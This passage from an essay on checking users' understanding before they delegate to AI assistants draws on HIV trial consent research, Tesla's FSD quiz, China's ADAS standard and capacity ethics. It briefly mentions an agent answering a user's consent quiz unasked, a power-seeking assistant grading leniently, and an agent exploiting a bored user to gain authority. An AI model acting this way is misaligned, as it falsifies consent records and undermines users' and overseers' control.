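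Asking more questions reduces both errors at once. With twenty true-or-false questions and a pass mark of 15, about 2% of guessers pass and about 1% of people who understand fail. But a longer check tires people out, and some who understand will give up before the end. It also doesn't screen out people who give the right answers without knowing what they mean.

### Right answers, wrong ideas

Researchers in South Africa tested how much the form of a question matters. According to aidsmap's *HIV vaccine trials*, they recruited 59 people who had attended information sessions about such trials. Most were possible candidates for an early trial, and six were already in one. The researchers assessed everyone's understanding of seven topics, including placebos, the right to withdraw and compensation for injury, in four ways:

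- participants rated their own understanding;
- they marked three statements on each topic as true or false;
- they explained the topic as if to a friend;
- they heard a short story about an imaginary volunteer, for instance one who wanted to leave the trial, and described what would or should happen next.

By their own ratings, 86% of participants seemed to understand well enough to consent. The figure was 82% on the true-or-false checklist, 69% on the explanations and 67% on the stories. The same people took all four tests, so at least 15 in every 100 seemed to understand well enough on the checklist but not on the stories.

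Some of the mistakes that the checklist missed were dangerous. One participant did well enough on the statements about placebos, but then explained that the vaccine and the placebo "both protect". Someone who believed that might take more risks with HIV after receiving only a placebo. An HIV vaccine can also make an uninfected person test positive for HIV antibodies. Another participant passed the statements about these false positives, but when asked to explain such a result in a vaccinated woman, said it meant that "she was not faithful".

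The study was small, and 92% of the participants had finished high school, so it may not show how people like Ana would do. Researchers also had to judge whether each spoken answer was good enough, so someone who understood a thing but explained it badly would score too low on explanations and stories. Poor explanation can't account for the two answers above, though, because both people stated a false belief clearly.

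Drawing on comparisons like this one, Mbogua, Mebrahtu and colleagues (2012) warn in *Training trial staff in the use of a mixed method assessment* that true-or-false forms "most likely measure memory only". They describe a tool that uses such questions for simple ideas and open-ended scenarios for complicated ones. Lindegger, Quayle and colleagues (2012) add in *A mixed-methods assessment of understanding (AoU) tool for AIDS vaccine trials* that true-or-false and multiple-choice tests can be difficult for people with little education or no experience of exams. So a true-or-false test can pass people who only remember the words, and it can also fail people who understand the idea but aren't used to tests.

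*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which reports on a March 2026 workshop of 30 experts, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a restaurant. The agent gives the first restaurant the user's address, fails to get a table, and tries another. A checklist might include the statement "The assistant may share my details to make bookings", which almost anyone would mark as true. A scenario question might be "Your first choice turned out to be full. Who has your address now?" Someone who thinks a failed booking leaves no trace would get this wrong, and would learn something about what they were permitting.

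Scenarios take more work because somebody has to judge the answers. If the company selling the service does the judging, it has a reason to be generous.

### Two questions before the car will steer

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible for the car. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it on April 10, 2026, the first approval in Europe. Drivers must complete a tutorial and a quiz before switching it on for the first time, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026).

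Stumpf's *Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe* describes the two questions in the quiz. One asks the driver to pick the picture that shows the system active. The other is "Are you responsible for safe vehicle operation while FSD (Supervised) is active?"

If the first question offered only two pictures, someone guessing at random would pass the quiz a quarter of the time. A real driver's chances are much better, because the other question gives away its answer. Even someone who had ignored the tutorial would probably guess that the carmaker wanted a "yes". Passing therefore doesn't show whether a driver has absorbed the point or just recognized a leading question.

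Tesla makes money when drivers pass its quiz. According to The Next Web, the system costs €99 a month for standard subscribers or €7,500 outright, and Tesla's European sales fell 27.8% in 2025. If a harder quiz kept out 1,000 standard subscribers, the company would lose €99,000 a month. This doesn't prove that Tesla made the quiz easy in order to sell more subscriptions, since a short quiz is also more convenient for drivers. But a company in this position has a good commercial reason to avoid failing customers who understand the product, and no such reason to look for customers who passed without understanding it.

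Stumpf says the tutorial and quiz help Tesla meet *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's international rules for systems of this kind. He describes the regulation as requiring drivers to be educated about what the system can do. The 2024 text is more modest. Its introduction says that safe use requires drivers to understand the system's capabilities, but that the regulation isn't meant to set requirements for drivers, and that neither it nor the approving authority can guarantee that drivers review and understand the maker's materials. The section on driver information requires carmakers to explain, clearly and free of charge, the driver's responsibilities, the system's limits and how to override it. That section doesn't mention a test, so a carmaker could comply with it by publishing a good video.

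The regulation relies much more on watching the driver. Above 10 km/h, the car must give a warning once the driver has looked away for five seconds and a stronger one within three more seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, it must prompt them to take control and finally stop safely. UNECE concedes that these systems can't directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

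RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas have driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system since its approval, without any relevant incidents. The authority attributes the system's safety to "continuous and strict monitoring of the driver" and doesn't mention the quiz. The distance is only about 600 kilometres per car. Every driver also had to take the quiz, so they can't be compared with drivers who didn't.

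The car can use a camera to check whether the driver is watching the road. An AI assistant can't rely on a similar check, because someone who has delegated their bills is expected to be doing something else. If the initial quiz is weak, the assistant may have no later way to detect that the person doesn't understand what they delegated.

### A double click in China

China has decided to make driver training part of a mandatory national standard for combined driver assistance systems. The standard, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Gasgoo, *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*). It will affect many people, because 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have had these systems (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*).

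The final standard's requirements for drivers are less clear. Both Li and Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) list user instructions and user training among the standard's requirements, but neither describes a test. The details appear in an earlier draft, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), and may have changed since.

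Under that draft, the system can't activate until the car has established that the driver has completed training and confirmed reading and understanding the instructions. Whenever the car starts, it has to identify the driver by biometrics, such as a face scan, or by an account login. The driver can confirm only while the car is stationary, must use at least two separate actions, such as a double click, and must confirm again at least every 30 days. The draft doesn't specify a quiz.

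Ge (2025), in *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation*, lists the training check at each start among the draft's differences from the UN regulation. The draft appeared six months after a Xiaomi car crash killed three people and raised public doubts about how companies advertised assisted driving. An April 2026 version still included driver training. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) names Xiaomi, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai subsidiary among the companies that helped write the standard. These companies know well how drivers misuse the systems, but a real exam would also have required them to turn away customers who failed it.

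Double-clicking to confirm "I have understood" is a form of self-rating, the method that gave the highest score in the South African study. The study's participants had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but a driver who double-clicks wants the system to start. Requiring two actions prevents accidental confirmations, but drivers can still confirm without thinking. Someone who keeps a car for five years would confirm their understanding at least 60 times, and there's little reason to think they would reread the instructions each time.

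The account login has a different weakness. It only checks that the driver knows the password, so if a couple shares an account, one of them could do the training and both could drive. The draft partly accounts for this by requiring the instructions for cars with several user accounts to warn about risks such as handing over the car without logging out.

A more promising part of the draft bases restrictions on what drivers do. If a driver stops paying attention for so long that the car has to stop itself, the system must stay off for at least 30 minutes and prompt the driver to read the instructions. Drivers can't avoid this restriction by guessing correctly. An assistant could do something similar when a user's behaviour reveals a misunderstanding. For example, if Ben cancelled three purchases in a week and complained that he had never agreed to them, the assistant could go back to asking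 before it bought anything.

### Saying yes out of habit

People who use AI agents already confirm many requests, and approval rates such as the 97% that Anthropic reported can't show how many of those approvals are thoughtless. If three in every 100 requests are bad, a perfectly careful user approves 97 and a user who never reads anything approves all 100.

A developer would have to look at the bad requests separately to tell careful users from careless ones, or add a few harmless fake requests that a careful reader would reject. Yan found that people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions that got through.

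People can also answer quizzes out of habit. If the correct answer is always "yes", or always the third option, they soon learn it and stop reading the question. Chloe might answer a monthly question about her assistant correctly for a year without thinking about it. Changing the scenario each month would make that harder, but it would also take up more of the attention she was trying to save by delegating.

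*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* suggests asking less often. An assistant could learn what its user normally wants and ask only before departing from that. For the most sensitive decisions, the paper proposes replacing the yes-or-no prompt with authentication, such as a password. It does not specify how unusual an action must be before the assistant has to ask.

Authentication slows people down and shows who is agreeing, but not whether they understand. Once people are used to typing a password, they do it as readily for a bad payment as for a good one. Authentication would still be valuable if someone else, such as the AI agent itself, might be answering the comprehension check.

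### When the assistant takes the test

A consent quiz on a web page is a form, and filling in forms is one of the main things people want agents to do. Suppose Ben asks his existing agent to set up a new purchasing service. The agent enters his business details, correctly answers five questions meant to check his understanding, and presses "continue". Ben never sees the questions. He hasn't tried to cheat, and the agent has done what he asked.

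People can also cheat by pasting the questions into a chatbot or photographing the screen. Current models can easily answer questions about a mandate, especially when the terms are on the same page. Anyone with a second assistant can therefore pass a true-or-false quiz that 5.5% of guessers would pass, and raising the pass mark wouldn't prevent this. Harder questions make things worse, because more of the people who answer honestly fail, but hardly any of those who use AI do.

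A developer could stop its own assistant from answering the check, but not a rival's. It could require a face scan, but that wouldn't show what Ben knew, only that he was in front of the camera. It could set a time limit or ask for spoken answers, but Ben could read an AI's answer aloud, while Ana, who is slow and needs the questions repeated, would run out of time. It could supervise people by video, as some universities do for online exams, but few people would put up with that to have their bills paid.

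Ana's case shows how hard it is to say what counts as cheating. An assistant that reads the questions aloud and explains the mandate in simple words gives her legitimate support. If it adds "the answer is the second one", it is taking the test for her. It might also do something in between, such as rewording a question until only one answer sounds sensible. A human helper can coach someone in the same way, often without meaning to. But a company can tune its assistant to get as many people as possible through the set-up, and the coaching would then happen in every conversation.

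If Chloe gets the answers from an AI because she already knows them and is bored, her consent would be no worse. Ben might do it because he would rather not hear about the risks, and he may waive that explanation knowingly. But an agent that fills in the form unasked never gives him the chance to decide. The record would also be false in both cases, and a regulator who looked at the scores would conclude that nearly everyone understood their mandate.

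Some questions are harder to outsource because they have no correct answer to look up. The assistant could ask, "What is the most I may spend in a month without checking with you?" and then treat the reply as the limit. Users would have a practical reason to answer for themselves, because an AI might choose a limit they didn't want. Answering would then be part of writing the mandate. Questions like this couldn't cover everything, since facts such as who pays for a mistake don't depend on what the user wants.

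### What an easy quiz can still do

Someone who likes Tesla's quiz could accept all of these criticisms and reply that its purpose is to teach drivers, which it can do even if it is useless for sorting them. Stumpf argues that it corrects a confusion by making clear who is accountable before drivers start to treat the car as a "robotic chauffeur". The name Full Self-Driving invites that confusion, and RDW felt the need to state that a vehicle with the system "is not self-driving".

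This is a good argument. Suppose that 5% of those 40,000 drivers, or 2,000 people, had believed the company would be responsible for the car's mistakes. The quiz couldn't identify them reliably, because many would have guessed the answer Tesla wanted, but that matters much less if nobody treats a pass as proof. Some would have answered "no" and found out that they were wrong, and others would have paused over a question they had never considered. If even half of the 2,000 changed their minds, 1,000 people would be driving with a better idea of their responsibility, and the quiz would have taken everyone else perhaps a minute.

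The argument works best for a mistake that is common, dangerous and can be corrected in one sentence. People probably make a few such mistakes about assistants, such as expecting to see every email before it is sent. If an assistant sends emails without a preview, asking users whether they will see one would be a better question than Tesla's, because the reassuring answer is wrong. Tesla could get a similar effect by describing a car that brakes too late and hits the one in front, and asking who is responsible.

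Correcting a belief doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. A driver can know that they are responsible and still look at their phone. UNECE warns that the better a system works, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it over time. One question on the first day does little to prevent this over months of uneventful driving.

Nobody seems to have measured how much drivers learn from Tesla's two questions, though it wouldn't be difficult. The company could give some new drivers only the tutorial and others the tutorial and the quiz, then ask all of them a month later who is responsible for the car. It could also compare how often each group had to be told to look at the road, since the cars already monitor that.

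## Matching the check to what is handed over

A developer has options between refusing everyone who fails a comprehension check and refusing no one. It could test people only when a mandate is risky, or require more understanding as the risk grows. It could also require the same understanding from everyone but check more carefully when a mistake would be serious, or respond to wrong answers with something milder than refusal. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have argued about similar choices for over forty years in deciding when a patient with declining mental capacity may still accept or refuse treatment.

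### The sliding scale

In 1982 a US presidential commission on medical ethics suggested that patients need less decision-making capacity when the decision has minor consequences. The bioethicist James Drane put the idea into a slogan, "The greater the risk, the stricter the standard". *Risk and Capacity*, by Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, quotes it in a history of the debate.

*The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (Culver and Gert, 1990) describes and then criticises Drane's three levels of requirements for patients. If a treatment is safe and effective, the patient only has to be aware of the situation and say yes. If the diagnosis is doubtful or the treatment somewhat dangerous, the patient must understand the risks and outcomes of the options. If the decision is dangerous and looks irrational to both doctors and the public, the patient must also give reasons that connect it to their own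 values, and those reasons can't be purely private or idiosyncratic.

On a scale like this, the assistant could read Ana's letters aloud after a simple yes. She would have to understand the likely mistakes before it paid her bills, and explain her reasons before it sold her house. Chloe might fail at the top level, because she delegates so much out of a dislike of making decisions, and a developer could easily call that reason idiosyncratic.

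The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who had worked on the commission's report, defended a similar view in *Deciding for Others* (1990). On their view, agreeing to a safe, life-saving operation requires very little competence, but refusing it requires a great deal. They accepted that a patient could therefore be competent to consent to the operation but not to refuse it, which many people find strange.

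Culver and Gert object that competence belongs to the person and shouldn't depend on which answer the person gives. They imagine two doctors who agree about everything they observe in a patient, including his reason for refusing more tests, but disagree about how dangerous his symptoms are. On Drane's scale, one doctor would call him competent and the other wouldn't. Two AI companies could likewise disagree about how risky it is to let software pay bills, and Ana's understanding of the arrangement would then count as good enough at one company but not at the other.

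Culver and Gert think doctors may sometimes overrule a patient who fully understands the decision, if refusing treatment would lead to death or serious permanent injury and benefit nobody. This is hard paternalism, but they would rather defend it openly than call the patient incompetent.

The legal scholar Elyn Saks asked a more awkward question about a standard that rises with the harm: "who is to define harm?" With an AI assistant, the developer would usually define it. If the developer considers a life with few decisions harmful in itself, it will hold Chloe to a higher standard because it disagrees with her about how to live.

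### Checking harder without asking for more

Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, accepts only part of the sliding scale. He thinks a riskier decision justifies requiring better evidence that someone has the necessary abilities, but doesn't change what those abilities are. The same reasoning applies to comprehension checks, although they test understanding rather than capacity.

The main argument for raising the standard itself is an analogy by the philosopher Ian Wilks. A middling acrobat may be competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one. Pugh replies that being able to walk a tightrope includes being able to do it safely, but being able to make your own decisions doesn't include making safe ones, because a person can fully understand a dangerous choice and still make it.

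Pugh also considers an argument by Thomas Douglas that doctors might reasonably set a more demanding test for refusing a helpful treatment than for accepting it, because wrongly judging a patient capable does more harm if they refuse. Pugh objects that this counts only one of the two possible errors. Wrongly judging someone incapable can mean treating them against their will, and that harm also grows with the stakes. Unlike a stricter threshold, a more thorough assessment can reduce both errors.

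Pugh's example is Elliot, an elderly man in hospital with a broken leg, who doesn't want to go back to his care home. The nurses think he may be depressed and confused. A specialist might find that he isn't depressed, which would prevent a false fail. His daughter might report that he has always said the opposite about the home, which would be a reason to talk to him further and might prevent a false pass. But thorough assessments take time and money, and they can distress people or make them doubt themselves, so Pugh would keep them for serious decisions.

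English law is fairly close to this. Shipsides and colleagues argue that the Mental Capacity Act has a single standard for every decision, and that risk matters indirectly, because a person must be able to understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. They compare two men with similar head injuries. One wants to put a small part of his savings into a risky investment, and the other wants to put in nearly everything. The second man has more to understand, including how he would pay for his care if he lost the money. Under the same rule, a mandate over all of Ana's savings would call for more questions than a mandate over her gas bill, but the standard for judging her answers would be the same.

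Risk and complexity don't always go together, though. "Send all my money to my nephew" is easy to understand, so more comprehension questions would add little, but it would be worth making sure that Ana really meant it. Shipsides and colleagues use the term "risk-investment" scale for putting more effort into an assessment when the stakes are higher. They find support for it in *Arskaya v Ukraine* (2013), where doctors had accepted a man's refusals of life-saving treatment at face value although he showed symptoms of a mental disorder. The European Court of Human Rights held that the failure to establish whether his refusals were valid contributed to a breach of his right to life.

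Wilks objected that a teacher who sets an easier exam has lowered the standard for passing, not just checked less carefully. Pugh answers that a student who scrapes through an easy exam still hasn't learned the material, so the exam has misclassified them. For a developer, then, "she passed our check" is never a complete defence, because the check is only evidence of what she understood.

I think Pugh is mostly right, but his view doesn't solve Douglas's problem. Even after a careful interview, some people's answers will be unclear, and somebody still has to decide whether those people pass. Whoever decides has to consider how bad each of the two errors would be.

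### A condition for a worthwhile check

Those drawbacks fit into a simple condition. Suppose a developer is considering adding a check to a mandate that many people want to give. A share u of these people don't understand the mandate. The check stops a fraction s of that group, and each person stopped avoids a net harm H, the harm the mandate would have done them minus the good. The average gain per person tested is u × s × H.

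The rest, 1 − u, do understand. A fraction f of them fail anyway, and each loses a benefit B. Everyone also spends time on the check, which costs c per person. The check is therefore worthwhile when:

u × s × H > (1 − u) × f × B + c

Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of people misunderstand the mandate, and that a check stops 60% of them, wrongly fails 10% of the others and costs £5 per person. Let H be the harm avoided by stopping someone who misunderstands, and B the benefit lost by wrongly failing someone who understands. For a high-stakes mandate, such as control of a savings account, H might be £500 and B £200. The average gain is then £90 per person and the cost is £19, so the check is well worth having. For a minor mandate, such as booking haircuts, H and B might both be £20. The gain is then £3.60 and the cost is £6.40, so the developer should skip the check. With these error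 rates, and with H and B equal, the check is worth having once each exceeds about £45.

The condition also puts a monetary value on Pugh's argument. The table compares the £5 quiz with a higher pass mark and a £50 conversation with a trained person, both of which catch more misunderstandings. The error rates are again invented.

| Check | Misunderstandings stopped (s) | False fails (f) | Cost per person (c) | Net gain, high stakes | Net gain, minor |
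|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short quiz | 60% | 10% | £5 | £71 | −£3 |
| Short quiz, higher pass mark | 90% | 50% | £5 | £60 | −£7 |
| Conversation | 90% | 2% | £50 | £82 | −£45 |

The conversation is the best check for handing over the savings account, but it would be absurd for the haircuts. Raising the pass mark makes both cases worse, though it would help with the savings account if it wrongly failed fewer people.

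B has to include the wrong of overruling someone who understood, and nobody knows how to put a number on that. The sum also leaves out what people learn from the questions and any harm to others, such as Ben's job applicants. And if people can't permit something without knowing what they are permitting, the developer needs their permission to book a haircut, however little money is at stake. But for a haircut it can rely on very little evidence, such as the fact that the person typed "book me a haircut".

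The biggest difficulty is that H can be negative. Suppose Ana's assistant would cost her £100 a year in wrong payments, but without it she would lose £300 to late fees and a disconnected gas supply. If she has no other help, stopping her leaves her £200 worse off, so H is −£200. For people in her position, the gain from the short quiz is −£36 each, before counting any costs. A more accurate quiz that stopped 90% of those who misunderstood would lower this to −£54. Better questions can't fix this, because the harm comes from correctly identifying that she misunderstood and then refusing her.

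An average can hide people like Ana. If one person in ten were in her position and H were £500 for the other nine, the average would be £430, and the developer would conclude that the check was well worth having.

### Grading mandates by autonomy

A developer who wants to vary the check needs a way to tell big mandates from small ones. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a scale based on the role left for the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without the user's involvement, and treats it as the developer's choice, so the same capable model can run at any level.

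They don't discuss testing users, so the last column below is only one way of applying their scale to a check.

| Level | User's role | What Ana's assistant might do | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Explain a letter when she asks | None |
| 2 | Collaborator | Draft a reply while she works on another, and let her edit it or take over | None |
| 3 | Consultant | Plan and handle the month's bills, asking what she prefers along the way | A question or two about what it does between consultations |
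| 4 | Approver | Pay bills alone, stopping only for passwords, problems or large payments | Scenarios about what it will do without asking |
| 5 | Observer | Run her finances, with an emergency off-switch as her only control | All five questions, put to her by a person |

The check still matters at level 4, even though the user approves the consequential actions. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at this level, and about an agent that exploits a bored user to gain more authority. They also note that an agent may have trouble telling which actions are consequential. Ana therefore needs to know beforehand what the assistant won't bring to her for approval.

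The scale measures how involved the user is, not how much is at stake. An agent that adds up figures unsupervised all night has a lot of autonomy, but it can do little damage if it has access only to a calculator. An agent at level 2 has less autonomy, but its mistakes could do more damage if it is helping someone sell a house. So a developer would have to consider what the agent has access to as well as its level.

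In *The Interposition Problem*, a contribution to a European Commission discussion forum, Valente (2026) suggests considering whether an action can be undone, how much it affects the user, how far it expresses who the user is, and whether a person has time to review it. A birthday message to Ana's sister involves little money but strongly expresses who Ana is. Valente would also count how much the agent has already done alone, since a hundred small actions can add up to a large transfer of control without any one triggering a check.

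### What could follow a wrong answer

A scale of mandates also lets the developer move people who fail the check, such as Ana, down a level instead of sending them away.

The neatest version uses her answers to set the limits, so that the mandate matches what she understood. If she knows that the assistant will pay the gas bill but doesn't realise that it may switch her supplier, it can be allowed to pay the bill but not to switch. Limiting the mandate would also turn H positive in the earlier example. If she had to approve each payment, she might avoid the £100 of wrong payments but lose £40 by missing some bills, leaving her £60 better off than with the full mandate. Some mandates are harder to divide, however. If Ben's agent can negotiate with a supplier but can't commit to anything, the supplier may not bother talking to it.

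Another option is to make the actions reversible. Suppose the bank holds every unusual payment for two days. If that cuts H for the savings account from £500 to £100, the gain from the short quiz falls to £18, slightly less than its cost of £19. A safeguard in the product can make the check unnecessary, and it also protects people who passed by luck. But a hold helps only if someone looks at the payment in time, and it doesn't cover actions outside the bank's control, such as sending a rude email.

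A trial period suits people who can't picture what they are agreeing to. For a month, the assistant could show Ana each payment it would have made and let her object. This tests both the assistant and her understanding, using her own bills. Rare events, such as the arrival of a forged invoice, may not come up in that month, so the trial should include some invented letters to show her what would happen.

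Waiting periods give people who rushed through the set-up time to reconsider. But a person who misunderstood the mandate will probably still misunderstand it a few days later, and if Ana's gas bill is overdue, the delay could cost her more than the mistake. Waiting makes the most sense for authority that nobody needs urgently, such as permission to sell investments.

If Ana fails because she can't hold all the terms in mind, she may do better with a supporter, though many people have no relative who could fill that role. Her niece could go through the questions with her and receive a record of any unusual payment. This fits the idea of supported decision-making, provided that Ana chooses the supporter and can dismiss them. But relatives are well placed to steal from old people, and a niece who helps set up the assistant could direct its payments to herself. The supporter should therefore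 be able to stop payments but not to make them or widen the mandate.

That leaves a human witness, someone independent who talks to the person and records what they said. The certifier for a lasting power of attorney does roughly this. A witness can rephrase a question, notice that a relative is answering for the person, and tell confusion from deafness. At £50 a conversation, this would be far too expensive for most mandates, but the average cost would be much lower if only people who failed a £5 quiz saw a witness. With the invented values above, 25% of people fail the short quiz (18% who misunderstand and 7% who understand), so the witness would add about £12.50 per person tested. The quiz would still let through people who misunderstood but passed by luck.

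### Who asks and who marks

All of this assumes that someone wants the check to work, but the developer has incentives that have little to do with whether Ana understands. As with Tesla's quiz, it has a commercial reason to make the check easy. It may also have a reason to make it hard, because a user who has correctly answered a question about losses is easier to blame for a loss.

The problem remains if the assistant runs the check, because its developer can tune it to pass people. A misaligned, power-seeking assistant would be an even worse examiner. Even an aligned one may grade too generously because, having just explained the mandate, it may read its own explanation into a vague answer.

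Buchanan and Brock separate the question of what standard people should meet from how to test them and who should decide whether they have met it. For AI mandates, different people could do these jobs. A regulator or standards body could set the minimum that users must understand for each kind of mandate. Researchers with no stake in sales could write the scenarios and try them on people like Ana. The assistant could read the questions aloud, the part it does best, while a separate system or a person marked the answers.

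Feng and colleagues propose a comparable check for the agents themselves, in which an outside body would test an agent and issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which it may operate. They suggest that this body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever a new tool or setting changed how the agent behaved. The certificate would reduce how much Ana had to take on trust, though it wouldn't show that she understood anything. A change of level would be a good moment to ask her again.

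Someone has to pay an independent examiner, and if the developer does, the examiner may want to keep the developer happy. An auditor could at least look for the problem directly by interviewing random samples of people who passed and people who failed, to see how many in each group understood. That would give estimates of s and f that the developer couldn't easily improve by changing the questions. The auditor could also send in testers who pretend to have a common misunderstanding, to see whether the check catches them.

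None of this is worth the trouble when an assistant is only booking haircuts, and the developer may as well run whatever check it likes. The case for having outsiders run the check is much stronger when the assistant will manage someone's savings.

### The European rule for overseers

Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act will soon require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes selecting job applicants. If Ben's business were in the EU and used his agent for that, he would have to make sure that whoever supervised it, possibly Ben himself, met this requirement.

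The duty doesn't apply yet. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into certain regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments that came into force in July 2026, gives the delay for the listed uses as 16 months and lists no change to the competence requirement.

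This is quite different from a comprehension check, because the organisation has to choose a suitable overseer and the Act doesn't require an exam or require the AI system to refuse anyone. The overseer also needs to know how to supervise the system, which the five questions don't test. The rule doesn't cover purely personal use of AI, so it wouldn't apply to Ana or Chloe.

The EU has meanwhile relaxed a broader rule. Article 4 used to require companies that provide or use AI to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they only have to take measures to support it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and was a particular burden on small ones. European law therefore requires less than before of people who use AI at work and have an employer to train them. A law that made Ana reach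 a fixed level of understanding at home, with nobody to train her, would be hard to reconcile with that.

### When the answer should be no

There is still a good case for refusing some people outright. Suppose Ben is about to let an agent sign any contract for his business, borrow in the business's name and pass these powers on to other agents. Stopping it would take weeks, because he would have to notify every bank and supplier it dealt with, and he would still be bound by the contracts it had signed. When asked what the agent can do without him, Ben says it will find him good prices and then check with him, so he hasn't understood that it can sign and borrow without his approval.

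Ben has described a different mandate from the one he would be giving, so he hasn't knowingly accepted its risk, and turning him down is soft paternalism at most. Milder responses, such as a trial or a reversible action, also work badly here. They protect people by letting them correct a mistake later, and Ben is about to give up most of his chances to do that. If the developer knows this and goes ahead, it can't plausibly say afterwards that he agreed.

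He also loses little without the broad mandate if the developer offers him a narrower one. He can have an agent that finds good prices and then checks with him, which is what he thought he was getting. In the condition, H is therefore very large and B is small. Suppose they are £20,000 and £200, and only one person in a hundred misunderstands the mandate. With the short quiz, the gain is £120 per person and the cost is about £25, so the check is worthwhile even when misunderstandings are rare.

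The refusal has to be firm to protect Ben. If he can get past it by typing a set phrase or clicking "continue anyway", he will probably do so, because he believes he understands. But once he can explain in his own words that the agent won't check with him, the developer no longer has a reason of this kind to hold him back, even if it thinks he is being foolish.

Valente would go further, with a "non-delegable core" of actions that no agent may take alone, whatever the user understands or wants. It would include binding contracts, irreversible medical decisions, and irreversible payments above a threshold the user sets. This would stop Chloe as well as Ben, so justifying it would mean defending hard paternalism or appealing to harm to others. It also seems too broad. Every purchase is a binding contract, so a strict reading would forbid an agent to buy printer paper, although the law has long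 let people authorise human agents to do that and much more. A more modest rule would firmly refuse only people who misunderstand, leaving Chloe free to delegate.

Ana is the hardest case for this approach. She may want a mandate that is hard to revoke, because she expects her memory to get worse and is afraid she will cancel it while confused. If she can't explain the mandate today, she will probably find it even harder later. She might still understand a simpler arrangement, in which she gives her niece a lasting power of attorney. The niece, who would have legal duties towards her, would then decide what the assistant may do.
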